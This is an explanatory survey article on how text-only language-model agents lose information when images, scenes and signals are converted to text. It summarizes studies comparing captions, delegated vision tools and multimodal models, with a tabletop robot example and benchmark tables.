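# Limits of text-only language-model agents in perceiving images, 3D data and signals, and how multimodal agents address them

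## What does an agent built on a language model take in?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are its best-known use. An agent connects such a model to something outside it, such as a web browser, a computer's command line or a robot arm. The model outputs an action, software carries it out, and the result is fed back to the model as input for the next action.

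People want agents to work with many kinds of data besides text. A web page has pictures and a layout, a robot's camera produces pixels, a depth scanner produces 3D coordinates, and a heart monitor records a series of voltages. A model that reads only text can't use any of these until another program converts them into written words or numbers. Newer models, called multimodal, take in some of this data directly. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much is lost in the conversion to text and how much of that loss multimodal models avoid.

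### Tokens, the loop and the harness

A language model processes text as tokens. *Models & Pricing*, a page in the documentation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, defines a token as the smallest unit of text the model recognizes, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Long or rare words usually split into several tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on these vectors.

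At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far: P(next token | token 1, …, token n). Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This process produces essays, code and commands to a robot arm. The sequence is the model's only input, so a fact about the table in front of the robot can affect the output only if it is in the sequence. If it is missing, the model still produces a likely continuation, which may be a fluent but wrong guess.

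An agent takes in only what its harness, the software around the model, puts into the sequence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls external tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop.

The textbook uses "LLM" both for systems that handle only language and for ones that also process images. This difference is central to questions about perception. A text-only model is a language model that takes only text as input, while a multimodal model also takes images or other non-text data. Each kind of input, such as text, images, audio, 3D data or time series, is called a modality.

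### Agents began with text

Early agents worked in environments described in text. *ALFWorld* (2020) converted ALFRED, a benchmark of visual household tasks, into text. A later paper that uses it, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), includes a sample. The agent reads "You are in the middle of a room", then a list of numbered objects such as an armchair and a coffee table, then an instruction to put a pillow in the armchair. It can respond with one of ten skills, such as going to, taking, opening, heating or cleaning an object. The agent has to do some planning, but it doesn't have to recognize objects by sight, because the text gives each one a name and a number. Doing well on these tasks therefore doesn't show whether it could find a pillow in a photograph.

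Next, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 by searching and navigating the web in a text-based browser. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The task suited a text-based browser because most of the evidence for such questions is already prose.

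Later agents also turned the world into text. *BrowserAgent* (2025) criticizes recent web agents, including Search-R1 and WebDancer, for relying heavily on extra tools that convert interactive pages into static text. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, describe web and phone agents that avoid the computation a heavy visual model requires by reducing a screen to simplified HTML or XML, the markup languages behind pages and apps.

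### One request, three designs

A robot arm above a table, with a camera pointing down, might be asked to "move the red cup to the left of the plate". The language model's input depends on the agent's design.

In the simplest design a text-only model gets a written scene. Some program, or a person, has already listed the objects by a fixed rule, which is called serialization. The model receives the request, the permitted actions and something like this, with positions in centimeters and x growing to the right:

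```
cup_1    red     x 62   y 30
cup_2    blue    x 15   y 44
plate_1  white   x 40   y 32
```

The model has to use these tokens to match "the red cup" to cup_1, work out that "left" means a smaller x, and output an action such as placing cup_1 at x 20, y 32. The harness sends the movement to the arm and then supplies an updated list with the cup's new position. Grounding, which means tying an answer or action to the right thing in the input, takes almost no work here because the label already identifies the object. But the list has no field for whether the cup is full of coffee, so the model can't work that out from the three lines, even if it matters.

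A text-only model can instead call a vision program. At the start it receives the request and a description of the available programs, but not the picture. One program might be a detector that takes a phrase and returns a box around the matching object. The model outputs a call for "red cup", the harness runs the detector on the camera image, and the model receives a line of text: left edge 410, top 220, right edge 480, bottom 310, confidence 0.91. A second call returns the plate's box. The model now has eight coordinates and two confidence scores, and must use them to choose a target. After the arm moves, the model needs another call to find out whether the cup landed in the right place.

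Mokaria and colleagues call this delegated perception and give HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT as examples. It is more flexible than the written scene because the model can query for details nobody thought to list, such as whether the cup is full, if one of the programs can determine that. But the model has to make the query, and nothing in a set of box coordinates suggests checking whether the cup is full.

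The multimodal design puts the camera image directly into the model's input sequence. DeepSeek's *Vision*, a guide for developers, describes how this works for the company's Flash model. The developer sends one message containing a block of text and a block of image data. The service shrinks a large image to roughly the pixel count of a 1300×1300 picture and converts it into at most 1,024 tokens. Each of these tokens is a vector representing a region of the picture, not a word. At those figures, a region averages about 40 pixels on a side.

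In many multimodal models, a network called an encoder turns raw data such as pixels into vectors. Fusion means combining several modalities inside one model. In late fusion, as Mokaria and colleagues use the term, a separate encoder processes the image first, and a trained layer then adapts its output for the language model. In early fusion, a single network handles text and image together from the start.

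Either way, the model receives the request and the picture together, and it usually still outputs text, such as the coordinates of a target. After the move, the harness can send a new photograph. Grounding is now harder because no label identifies the cup as cup_1, so the model has to connect the words "red cup" to the right few regions out of a thousand.

Mokaria and colleagues conclude from the systems they survey that fusing modalities generally works better than converting everything to language. This evidence is suggestive, but the systems also differ in their underlying models and training, so perception may not account for the whole gap. Even a multimodal model may not receive the images a user uploads. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes a file-input service, opened to developers in November, that takes PDFs, Office files and images and puts them through "plain-text extraction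 or rich-layout parsing" before they enter the conversation. If a developer uploads a diagram this way, a multimodal model may receive only the words on it.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose the arm puts the cup down on the right of the plate. Three quite different things could have gone wrong, and the outcome alone doesn't show which one did.

The model may never have received the data. Perhaps the written list left out colors, or the model never called the detector for the plate. Data can also be lost when the input is a photograph. DeepSeek's resizing reduces a 5000×5000 image to about 7% of its pixels, so a cup 100 pixels wide shrinks to 26 pixels, less than the width of one region.

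Benchmarks can also include material that a text-only model can't take in. In notes from August 2026, DeepSeek states that its text model V4 Flash "ignores the multimodal elements" in two agent tests, ApexBench and Agents' Last Exam. V4 Flash scored 25.2 on Agents' Last Exam in July. An experimental version with vision, which DeepSeek rates as equal to V4 Flash on pure text, scored 27.3 in August. The difference is small, but it is impossible to tell from the two scores how many of the text model's failures came from material it never received.

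The model may also misread data it has received. For example, the red cup is clearly in the picture, but the model aims at an orange bowl. In the delegated design, the detector can make this mistake instead. The language model then gets a false statement with a high confidence score and has no picture to check it against.

The model may instead have read everything correctly, including both positions, but made a mistake in its reasoning. It may have chosen a larger x for "left", or interpreted "left" from the robot's side of the table when the speaker was standing opposite.

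Missing data requires a change to the harness, misreading requires a better encoder or detector, and bad reasoning requires a better language model. An engineer can often tell these failures apart. The harness's log shows what the model received. Asking only for the positions of the cup and the plate tests whether the model reads them correctly. Supplying the correct positions as text and repeating the original request tests its reasoning.

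The last two are harder to separate in a multimodal model, because one network does both and its description of the image is an output that can be wrong. Most benchmarks report a plain success rate, which mixes all three.

### Which models still read only text

Some strong models still accept only text in late 2026. The documentation page *GLM-5.3* lists text as the only supported input for the flagship model of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, with a limit of a million tokens. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek's V4 Pro also lists text as the only input type.

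Z.ai and DeepSeek have both added visual input to their cheaper lines first. Z.ai's *Model Overview* describes GLM-5.3-Flash as the first natively multimodal model in its series and lists video, images, text and files as input. DeepSeek replaced the text-only V4 Flash with the multimodal V4.1 Flash on September 10, 2026. It had also planned to withdraw V4 Pro, or had at least left that open, but kept it running "in response to user demand".

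Reading only text is not much of a handicap when the material is already text. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5% for its text-only GLM-5.3, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which accepts images, reached 88.1% in September, but the task includes no images.

### What deployed agents take in

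The best evidence on agents in use comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. All questions were optional, and the results on modalities cover 29 systems.

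Of those, 93% accept natural-language text, which works out to 27 of 29. Some of these agents may also accept images, so the share that reads only text could be lower. However, Pan and colleagues describe support for other modalities as relatively limited, and the largest planned growth is in images, video, spatiotemporal data (measurements tied to place and time) and scientific data formats.

Of the deployed systems, 51.7% also ingest real-time signals other than user input. Because support for non-text input is so limited, many of those signals presumably reach the language model as text. Three of the interviewed teams, all working on scientific problems, use a design similar to the delegated one, pairing a general reasoning model with specialized models, for example for chemistry.

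Teams said they start with the modalities that are easiest to measure, validate and debug. For text, they have established evaluation methods, people who can check the output, and fairly quick rounds of improvement. Multimodal agents have weaker signals of correctness and need more complicated infrastructure and more expensive data pipelines, so teams often postpone them until the text version is reliable enough. Pan and colleagues also link five of the 20 cases to a pattern in which errors grow with the complexity of the task, especially when a system combines different kinds of data. A human often checks the result in such cases.

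The sample of 29 systems is small, and the respondents probably come disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed rates, and the data predates every model named in the previous section. The reasons may stay relevant for longer than the percentages, because they are mostly about cost and checking, and better vision in the model removes only part of those problems. A reviewer can catch a wrong sentence by reading the log, but has to open the photograph to see that the model misread it.

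## What is lost when a scene or a signal is put into words?

The written list in the tabletop example left out whether the red cup was full. An inequality in information theory describes this kind of loss. A less obvious problem is that even a complete description has to arrange a nonlinear scene as a single line of text.

### The information argument

Suppose a program writes a description C of an image X. Later someone asks a question Q, and the correct answer is Y. If the program wrote C before anyone knew Q, then

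I(Y;C|Q) ≤ I(Y;X|Q)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". So I(Y;X|Q) is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and I(Y;C|Q) is the same quantity for the description. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, an image that settles it supplies one bit, while a description that omits the relevant detail supplies none.

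The proof is short. The program had only X to work from, so C adds nothing for a person who has both the image and the question. The information in the image then splits into two parts:

I(Y;X|Q) = I(Y;C|Q) + I(Y;X|C,Q)

The last term is what the image would still add for someone who has read the description. It can't be negative, which gives the inequality, and it equals the loss.

The loss is zero when C keeps everything in X that the answer depends on. "The cup is red" can replace the photograph if the question is about the cup's color. A transcript of a printed letter can replace the letter for questions about its wording, but it doesn't show whether the signature is in blue ink.

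The inequality also holds when the program has the question in advance, but a very short description can be enough in that case because it only has to support one answer. Without the question, the description has to cover whatever people might ask.

### How much fits in a caption

A picture made of a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colors can hold up to 16,384 bits, because each of its 4,096 cells takes 4 bits. A 50-word caption at about 12 bits a word holds 600 bits, less than 4% of that. Even 12 bits is a generous estimate, because it assumes that every word is chosen freely from a list of 4,096, whereas real words are partly predictable from the ones before them.

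Real scenes contain far less information than the maximum. A grid needs 16,384 bits only if each cell's color is independent of the others, as in television static. In most pictures, neighboring cells match and objects have familiar forms. One sentence can exactly describe a picture of a 10 by 10 square on a plain background, which takes about 20 bits: nearly 12 for the square's position (55 × 55 possibilities) and 4 for each of the two colors.

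Captions of richer scenes still drop positions and shapes. Locating an object to the exact cell takes 12 bits, and "in the upper left" supplies only 2 of them, so describing ten objects this way loses 100 bits of position. An irregular outline can take even more bits than a position. If it has 100 steps and each can go straight, left or right, it can take up to 158 bits, about a quarter of the whole caption, for one object. Words like "round" and "jagged" are too general to specify the edge of a particular torn sheet of paper.

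### What captions lose in practice

The experiment in *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) closely follows the inequality. It used 657 images of everyday scenes, documents, shopping pages and robot workspaces, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions. Multimodal models captioned the images without seeing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, then answered from the caption alone. The researchers had already discarded questions that Qwen2.5 72B could answer at above-chance rates without a caption.

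Scores with captions from strong proprietary models were 9.2% to 16.4% lower than when the same models answered from the images. For example, an application that gets 90% right with images would get roughly 74% to 81% with captions. For open models, the drop was 11% to 32.4% overall and more than 40% on the robot scenes, where many questions are about space and what can be done with an object.

A different model answered in the caption condition, so some of this gap may come from Qwen2.5's mistakes in reading the captions rather than from missing information. The captioner's choices also matter, since models about 1% apart on ordinary image questions could differ by up to 32% in how useful their captions were.

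School exams give a milder result. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) covers 610 illustrated questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. GPT-4o captioned every image twice, once with the exam question in view and once without it. The text-only model DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.9% using captions written with the question in view, 74.1% using those written without it, and 66.8% with no caption. Withholding the question made the captions about twice as long but did not lower accuracy.

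This is probably because an exam illustration usually has an obvious point, which a captioner can guess. But no run used the images themselves, and both sets of captions may have dropped the same details.

The inequality also limits only the information available in the input, so a model given a picture may still use it badly. *BLUEX Revisited* cites an earlier study of Brazil's national school exam in which GPT-4 often did better with captions than with the images.

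### Flattening

A harness can preserve everything by writing out all 4,096 color values, which uses thousands of tokens. The two sides of the inequality are then equal for every possible question, and a short program could redraw the picture exactly, but the language model still receives it as one long line.

If the harness writes the 64-column grid row by row with one token per cell, the cell in row r and column c is at position 64r + c, with everything numbered from zero. The cell to its right is 1 position away, and the cell below it is 64 away. A vertical line ten cells tall therefore spans 577 tokens. To recognize the line, the model has to keep track of the row length and connect cells at intervals of 64. If some values take two tokens, the interval changes from row to row.

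Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, call this mismatch serialization friction. They trained two models on each task, giving the same grids to GLM-4-9B as text and to Glyph, which connects a GLM model to a vision encoder, as pictures.

One task was to transpose a matrix, or swap its rows and columns. Accuracy with text fell from 92.7% on 12 by 12 matrices to 0.8% on 20 by 20 ones, while accuracy with pictures was still 90.8% at the larger size. Another task was Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbors. Accuracy with text fell from 86.5% on 4 by 4 grids to 46.6% on 8 by 8 grids, while accuracy with pictures stayed above 99.7%.

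To check whether the vision encoder alone explained the difference, Lo and colleagues printed the flattened matrix as an image, with the numbers running on like a paragraph. This did worst, below both the plain text and the grid. So the arrangement matters, and turning text into pixels doesn't help by itself.

Their third task, splitting a matrix into two triangular factors, is less convincing. The text model scored 99.8% on 3 by 3 matrices after training on that size alone, but 0.6% after training on a mixture of sizes. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of text. Lo and colleagues also caution that the two conditions differ in encoder, tokenization and earlier training. The models are small, so the exact sizes at which text failed are weak evidence about frontier models.

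Frontier models do have a related weakness in copying and reformatting data, though. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings of two symbols and to reformat lists of measurements. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs that fit easily in their context windows. On longer inputs, accuracy often dropped well below 50%.

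Wen and colleagues think the models find their place by matching the last few tokens to a similar stretch earlier on, rather than by tracking position, and then output whatever came next there. This goes wrong when many stretches look alike. In strings of 1,000 tokens made from a short repeated block, copying got worse as random changes left more of the repetition intact. A flattened picture with a large patch of sky is repetitive in much the same way, although Wen and colleagues didn't test pictures.

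One remedy is to give each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. One-layer models trained to copy with this numbering made no errors on strings up to 1,000 times longer than their training examples. General language models with the same change also copied better, with little loss in common-sense reasoning, but the largest had only 1.4 billion parameters. For now, an agent that can run code can use a program to copy text or find neighboring cells.

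A model can also get the layout wrong when it is given a picture. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested Claude Opus on images of 15-by-15 grids with some cells filled in black. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cells and false ones, was only about 30%, and adding gridlines raised it by three points.

*Beyond Counting*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, introduced EmojiGrid, a benchmark of emoji arranged in grids, mostly from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8. On spatial relations, the best of 25 multimodal models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 81% and people scored 90%. On connected groups and alignments, the model scored 70% and people scored 89%. But EmojiGrid has no text version, so it can't show whether the same models would do better or worse with a written grid.

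### The same geometry as text and as a diagram

*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk et al., 2026) compares text and pictures on 2,500 simple geometry problems in 25 categories. In a typical problem, the model has to decide whether three points lie on a line, or which of two triangles is larger. One version gives the coordinates as text, another shows the labeled points as dots on a grid, and a third shows the full figure with its lines. The models have to answer without writing out any reasoning.

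These are the average accuracies, in percent, across the models tested:

| Task | Text | Dots | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing areas | 55.1 | 33.6 | 50.6 |
| Basic coordinate tasks | 32.4 | 19.2 | 53.4 |
| Circle properties | 59.4 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Intersections and lengths | 26.1 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Reflections and rotations | 12.1 | 27.9 | 18.6 |
| Parallel and perpendicular lines | 51.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
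| Special lines in a triangle | 32.8 | 57.3 | 42.8 |
| Triangles with circles | 35.2 | 47.6 | 39.4 |
| Symmetry | 65.4 | 50.0 | 68.9 |

Full diagrams beat text in seven of the nine groups, but mostly by modest margins, much smaller than the differences between models. Dots did worse than text in five groups and were the best of the three formats in the other four. The detailed results also compare text-only models with different, multimodal ones. Overall, this is fairly good evidence that the better format depends on the task, but weak evidence that pictures are better in general.

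The results of one text-only model, LLaMA-3.1 70B, suggest why. It scored 97% on whether a polygon is symmetric about the vertical axis, which is easy to see from the coordinates because each point has a partner with the sign of its x flipped. It scored 54%, close to guessing, on parallel and perpendicular lines. Those questions require comparing slopes, and the model had to answer without writing out the calculation. The coordinates contain enough information to answer both kinds of question, so a model allowed to work step by step could do much better on the lines.

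The best proprietary model scored about 65% overall, while people working from the dots scored about 74.5% on the multiple-choice questions. The proprietary models were from the GPT-4.1 family, which is now old. Abdullaeva and colleagues also marked any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so some of the errors are unrelated to geometry.

Multimodal models had a similar problem. Abdullaeva and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, for eight of the yes-or-no tasks. On full diagrams, the classifier was 92.6% accurate with the encoder unchanged and 97.4% accurate when they trained the encoder too. Comparing it with models that lacked this training isn't fair, because the classifier had thousands of practice examples, but the result shows that an encoder's vectors can contain the answer while the language model attached to such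 an encoder fails to use it.

### What models learn about appearance from text

People write a lot about how things look, so a text-only model may have learned much about appearance without any images. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model write programs that drew shapes, objects and whole scenes, including a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. The drawings often had the right parts in sensible places but lacked texture, precise shapes and proper contact between objects.

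Sharma and colleagues then used about 80,000 of these drawings, blended into 1.3 million training images, to train a vision network from scratch. They froze the network and trained one final layer to sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. It got 36.2% right. An untrained network got 4.4% by the same method, and one trained on real photographs of places got 55.6%. The run without any GPT-4 drawings is a cleaner test, because OpenAI also made a version of GPT-4 with vision. That run still reached 33.6%, so the drawings evidently contain some accurate information about how the world looks.

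The models were much worse at recognition. Volunteers made drawings in an interface that recorded each one as code, and the models had to pick the right label out of five, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 got 23% on objects and 21% on scenes. Only GPT-3.5 did clearly better than chance, with 38% on scenes. This matters for agents because they must read a serialized scene from a list of shapes and coordinates.

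In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) separately tested two skills that drawing requires, writing the code and composing the picture. When a prompt gave the position, size and color of every shape, all eight text-only models wrote nearly perfect code for a 24 by 24 canvas. When the prompt only named a subject, the models had to invent the layout, and their average scores from the stricter of two automated judges ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5. Since the weaker models could write the code, their low scores reflect an inability to compose the picture.

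*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Marjieh and colleagues comparing language models' sensory judgments with people's. They asked the models to judge the similarity between pairs of colors, sounds and other stimuli. The answers reproduced the color wheel and the pitch helix, a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

Text-only models do less well at rating single words. Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate words on many dimensions. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) summarizes the results: text-only models came closest to people on dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which training on some of the human ratings improved models substantially. That training may have taught them about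 the senses, or just how people use the rating scale.

Adding images to training doesn't clearly improve how well a model rates the strength of a word's relation to each sense. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models came closer to human ratings, but none agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other. GPT-4o, which is multimodal, was further from the human ratings than GPT-4.

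Prompts can also change how a text-only model represents a scene. When Wang and colleagues asked text-only Qwen3 models to imagine seeing what a caption describes, the models' internal representations of the captions became more similar to an image-only encoder's representations of the matching pictures. Adding random visual words to the captions made them less similar, so visual vocabulary alone didn't explain the gain. Accuracy on 2,334 yes-or-no questions about captioned images rose only slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

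All this suggests that text models know something about appearance. They may still lack reference, the connection between words and things in the world. *Language writ large* argues that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people make this connection. A model without it could still have learned that zebras have stripes. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats it as an open question how much human meaning depends on such grounding.

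For an agent, the more pressing limit is that knowledge of how things usually look can't replace the missing term in the inequality, I(Y;X|C,Q). That knowledge helps a model fill in typical details, but an agent often has to answer questions about unusual ones. Nedungadi and colleagues found a similar divide inside the models. From a model's internal activations before it wrote any code, they could predict roughly where on the canvas it would draw. But in the two models they examined closely, they could predict only the layout that other models also tended to produce for the same prompt, and nothing specific to the picture the model then drew.

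## How well does a text-only model do when other programs see for it?

A text-only model can match a multimodal model of its own size, and sometimes beat it, if another program gives it a good enough description of the input. The hard part is getting the right facts into that description.

### Captions written in advance

In the simplest arrangement, which Yang and colleagues tested, a captioner describes the image without access to the question, and a text-only model answers from that caption. The captioner runs only once per image, which is convenient for an agent that keeps a long record of screenshots or camera frames.

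In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) tested how well a model answers questions about an agent's stored images when it reads captions instead of seeing the images. They kept only questions that could be answered from the dataset's own reference captions. The multimodal model Qwen3-VL-4B got 53.9% of these right from the images and 75.6% from the reference captions. Its score fell to 48.6% with captions it had written itself and to 46.9% with GPT-4o-mini's captions. According to an automated check, only 67.3% of the records with Qwen's captions and 60.8% of those with GPT-4o-mini's still contained enough information to answer the question.

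So text can be easier for a model to use than pixels if the text contains the answer. The 75.6% figure overstates how well this works in general, though, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that the reference captions could answer.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, gave eight open multimodal models captions in place of images on nine benchmarks. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the models scored at least as well with captions as with images. On some of those benchmarks, models hardly need the image. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with pictures, they averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% with neither image nor caption.

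Captions were a worse substitute for images on CLEVR, a set of questions about the properties and arrangement of simple solids in computer-drawn scenes. In one scene, a small yellow cube was half hidden behind another cube. The caption described the yellow cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model that read the caption answered that it was a cylinder. With the image, the model answered correctly.

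Both studies used multimodal models to read the captions, which may understate how well a text-only model would do. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that multimodal models became badly overconfident when given a description instead of an image, and often did worse than the language models they were built on.

### Programs written without looking

If the question comes first, the language model can specify what to look for. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, an early system of this kind. GPT-3 received a question and some worked examples, and wrote a short program without seeing the image. An interpreter then ran the program on the image line by line. Each line could call one of 20 modules, including an object detector, a cropping function and a small model that answers simple questions about a picture. To find out whether a small truck was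 to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program located the people, cropped the area on one side of them and checked the crop for a truck.

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had OpenAI's Codex write ordinary Python instead. One of their questions asks how many muffins each kid in a photo can have if they share fairly. Simplified, the program does this:

```
muffins = find(photo, "muffin")       # 8 boxes
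kids    = find(photo, "kid")          # 2 boxes
answer  = len(muffins) // len(kids)   # 4
```

Python does the division, so the answer is right whenever the counts are. If the detector misses both kids, the program divides by zero and crashes. A person would look at the photo again, but Codex has already finished writing the program by then.

The gains in accuracy were modest on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about everyday photos. On a sample from GQA, VisProg scored 50.5% by taking a vote over five runs, while its question-answering module scored 47.8% when given the whole question at once. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it used for simple questions. The best system trained on GQA had reached 72.1%. ViperGPT's gain was larger for finding an object from a description, where it scored 72.0% and its detector alone scored 55.0%.

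A more lasting benefit is that a person can read every intermediate result. Gupta and Kembhavi reviewed about 100 runs per task and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples. They estimated that a better question-answering module could add up to 24 points on a task that compares two photos. Rewording instructions after reading the intermediate results raised the F1 score for labeling people and objects by name from 63.7% to 75.7%.

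Researchers still use the design with newer language models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs and separate models to find objects and answer questions about them.

### Questioning a vision model

An agent can also call a vision model as a tool, read the answer and then decide what to ask next. *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash* (Morishige, 2026) described a working setup in August 2026, a month before DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with a multimodal model. V4 Flash returned an error for any image, but a set of plugins from Qwen let it send questions to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a multimodal model running on a separate machine, and get text back.

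Morishige asked the agent, V4 Flash, to fix a web page on which a button stuck out of its box. V4 Flash took a screenshot and used the vision model to check whether the button crossed the box's right border. It then read the page's code and calculated that the contents needed about 382 pixels but had only 312. After changing one line, it repeated the check on a new screenshot but treated the answer as unreliable. It switched to a tool that returns coordinates, which put the button's right edge at 639 and the box's at 655, so the button now fit.

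This is one easy task, but it shows why follow-up calls are useful. The agent could replace a vague question with a comparison of two numbers. The drawback, Morishige found, is that the vision model returned only what the agent asked for. A multimodal model that received a photo of two construction workers directly also mentioned that it couldn't tell whether they wore gloves or safety shoes, because a fence and clothing hid their hands and lower legs.

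Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, tested the arrangement on four benchmarks. They trained a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe images and answer follow-up questions from a text-only model over as many as five turns. These are the scores in percent:

| System | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
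| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, untrained for the role | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the vision model | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, text only, with the vision model | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 with the vision model beat GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks. But on MathVision, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o without any image, which means much of its lead there comes from being better at mathematics. The two GPT-4o rows are a cleaner test of the text channel because the same model reasons in both. GPT-4o scored between 3.6 and 6.8 points lower on three benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on MathVista when it got its information through conversation.

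The back-and-forth between the two models added little. When Huang and colleagues allowed the vision model only one reply, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The vision model had the question from the start, so its first description could focus on the relevant parts. The vision model's mistakes also led GPT-4o to wrong answers. On a sizable group of MMMU Pro questions, GPT-4o was right when it had the image and wrong when it relied on the smaller vision model.

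In *SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision model with 3 billion parameters (3B) passed structured notes to an 8B text-only model instead of conversing freely with it. The vision model could crop the image or extract its text, and it updated the notes when the text-only model requested more information. In one example, the first notes described only a church building. The vision model then zoomed in on a poster and added that the poster showed a person holding a dove, which answered the question.

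This pair scored 60.8% on MMMU, compared with 51.6% for the 32B Qwen2.5-VL. But that 32B score looks suspiciously low, because the 7B version scored 51.1% on the same test. On MIA-Bench, which tests complicated instructions about images, the 32B model scored 89.6% and the pair scored 84.1%.

### A campus robot that reads its surroundings

When an agent repeatedly faces the same kinds of question, a fixed program can write the report. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, built such a system for a robot driving around a university campus. The final test had 1,328 multiple-choice questions, each about a different camera frame. The questions covered how many objects of a type were visible, the distance and direction of the nearest one, what type of object was nearest, and what was closest to the robot's path. Each question had three options, so guessing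 would score about 33%.

The system first runs two object detectors on the frame. It accepts an object if either detector is at least 50% confident or both are at least 35% confident. A third detector, which can search for anything named in words, adds only object types that the first two missed. Xu and Sankar limited its role after it reported 86 benches in a frame that had none.

The system then estimates each object's distance in four ways: from where the object meets the ground, from the difference between two camera views, from the usual height of such objects, and from a neural network's depth prediction. It uses the median, which limits the effect of one bad estimate. The object's horizontal position in the image gives its direction.

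Finally, a serializer, which is ordinary code, writes all this out. Part of one scene looks like this in condensed form:

```
bikes     4                 nearest: over 15 m, left
bollards  7 (2 uncertain)   nearest: 5 to 15 m, left
doors     2 (2 uncertain)   nearest: over 15 m, center
nearest object overall: floor sign, then bollard
```

A text-only Qwen2.5 model reads the list and answers. The system scored 78.9% with the 7B version, while the multimodal Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.6% from the camera image. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.7 to 6.9 points. At 3B, the scores were 76.7% and 69.1%.

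The gains came from questions about distance and counting, on which the text system was 18.9 and 13.6 points better, respectively, at 7B. It was 6.2 points worse at identifying the nearest type of object, and there was no clear difference on the other two kinds of question.

The comparison favors the text system because Xu and Sankar had trained its two main detectors on other recordings from the same campus dataset, while the multimodal model had no training on that data. The text system also had two camera views instead of one. The test frames came from the same 21 recordings that the researchers had used to develop the text system, although each was at least 1.5 seconds from any development frame. The results therefore don't show how well the text system would work on another campus.

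### Why the distance bands helped

On the development questions, Xu and Sankar also tried replacing the detectors' output with the dataset's human annotations, so that every object was correct. The reader scored 95.5% when it received these annotations as a serialized list and 80.4% when it received them as a prose caption. Xu and Sankar used these questions while building the system, so the exact size of the gap is only exploratory, but it is large for a change in format.

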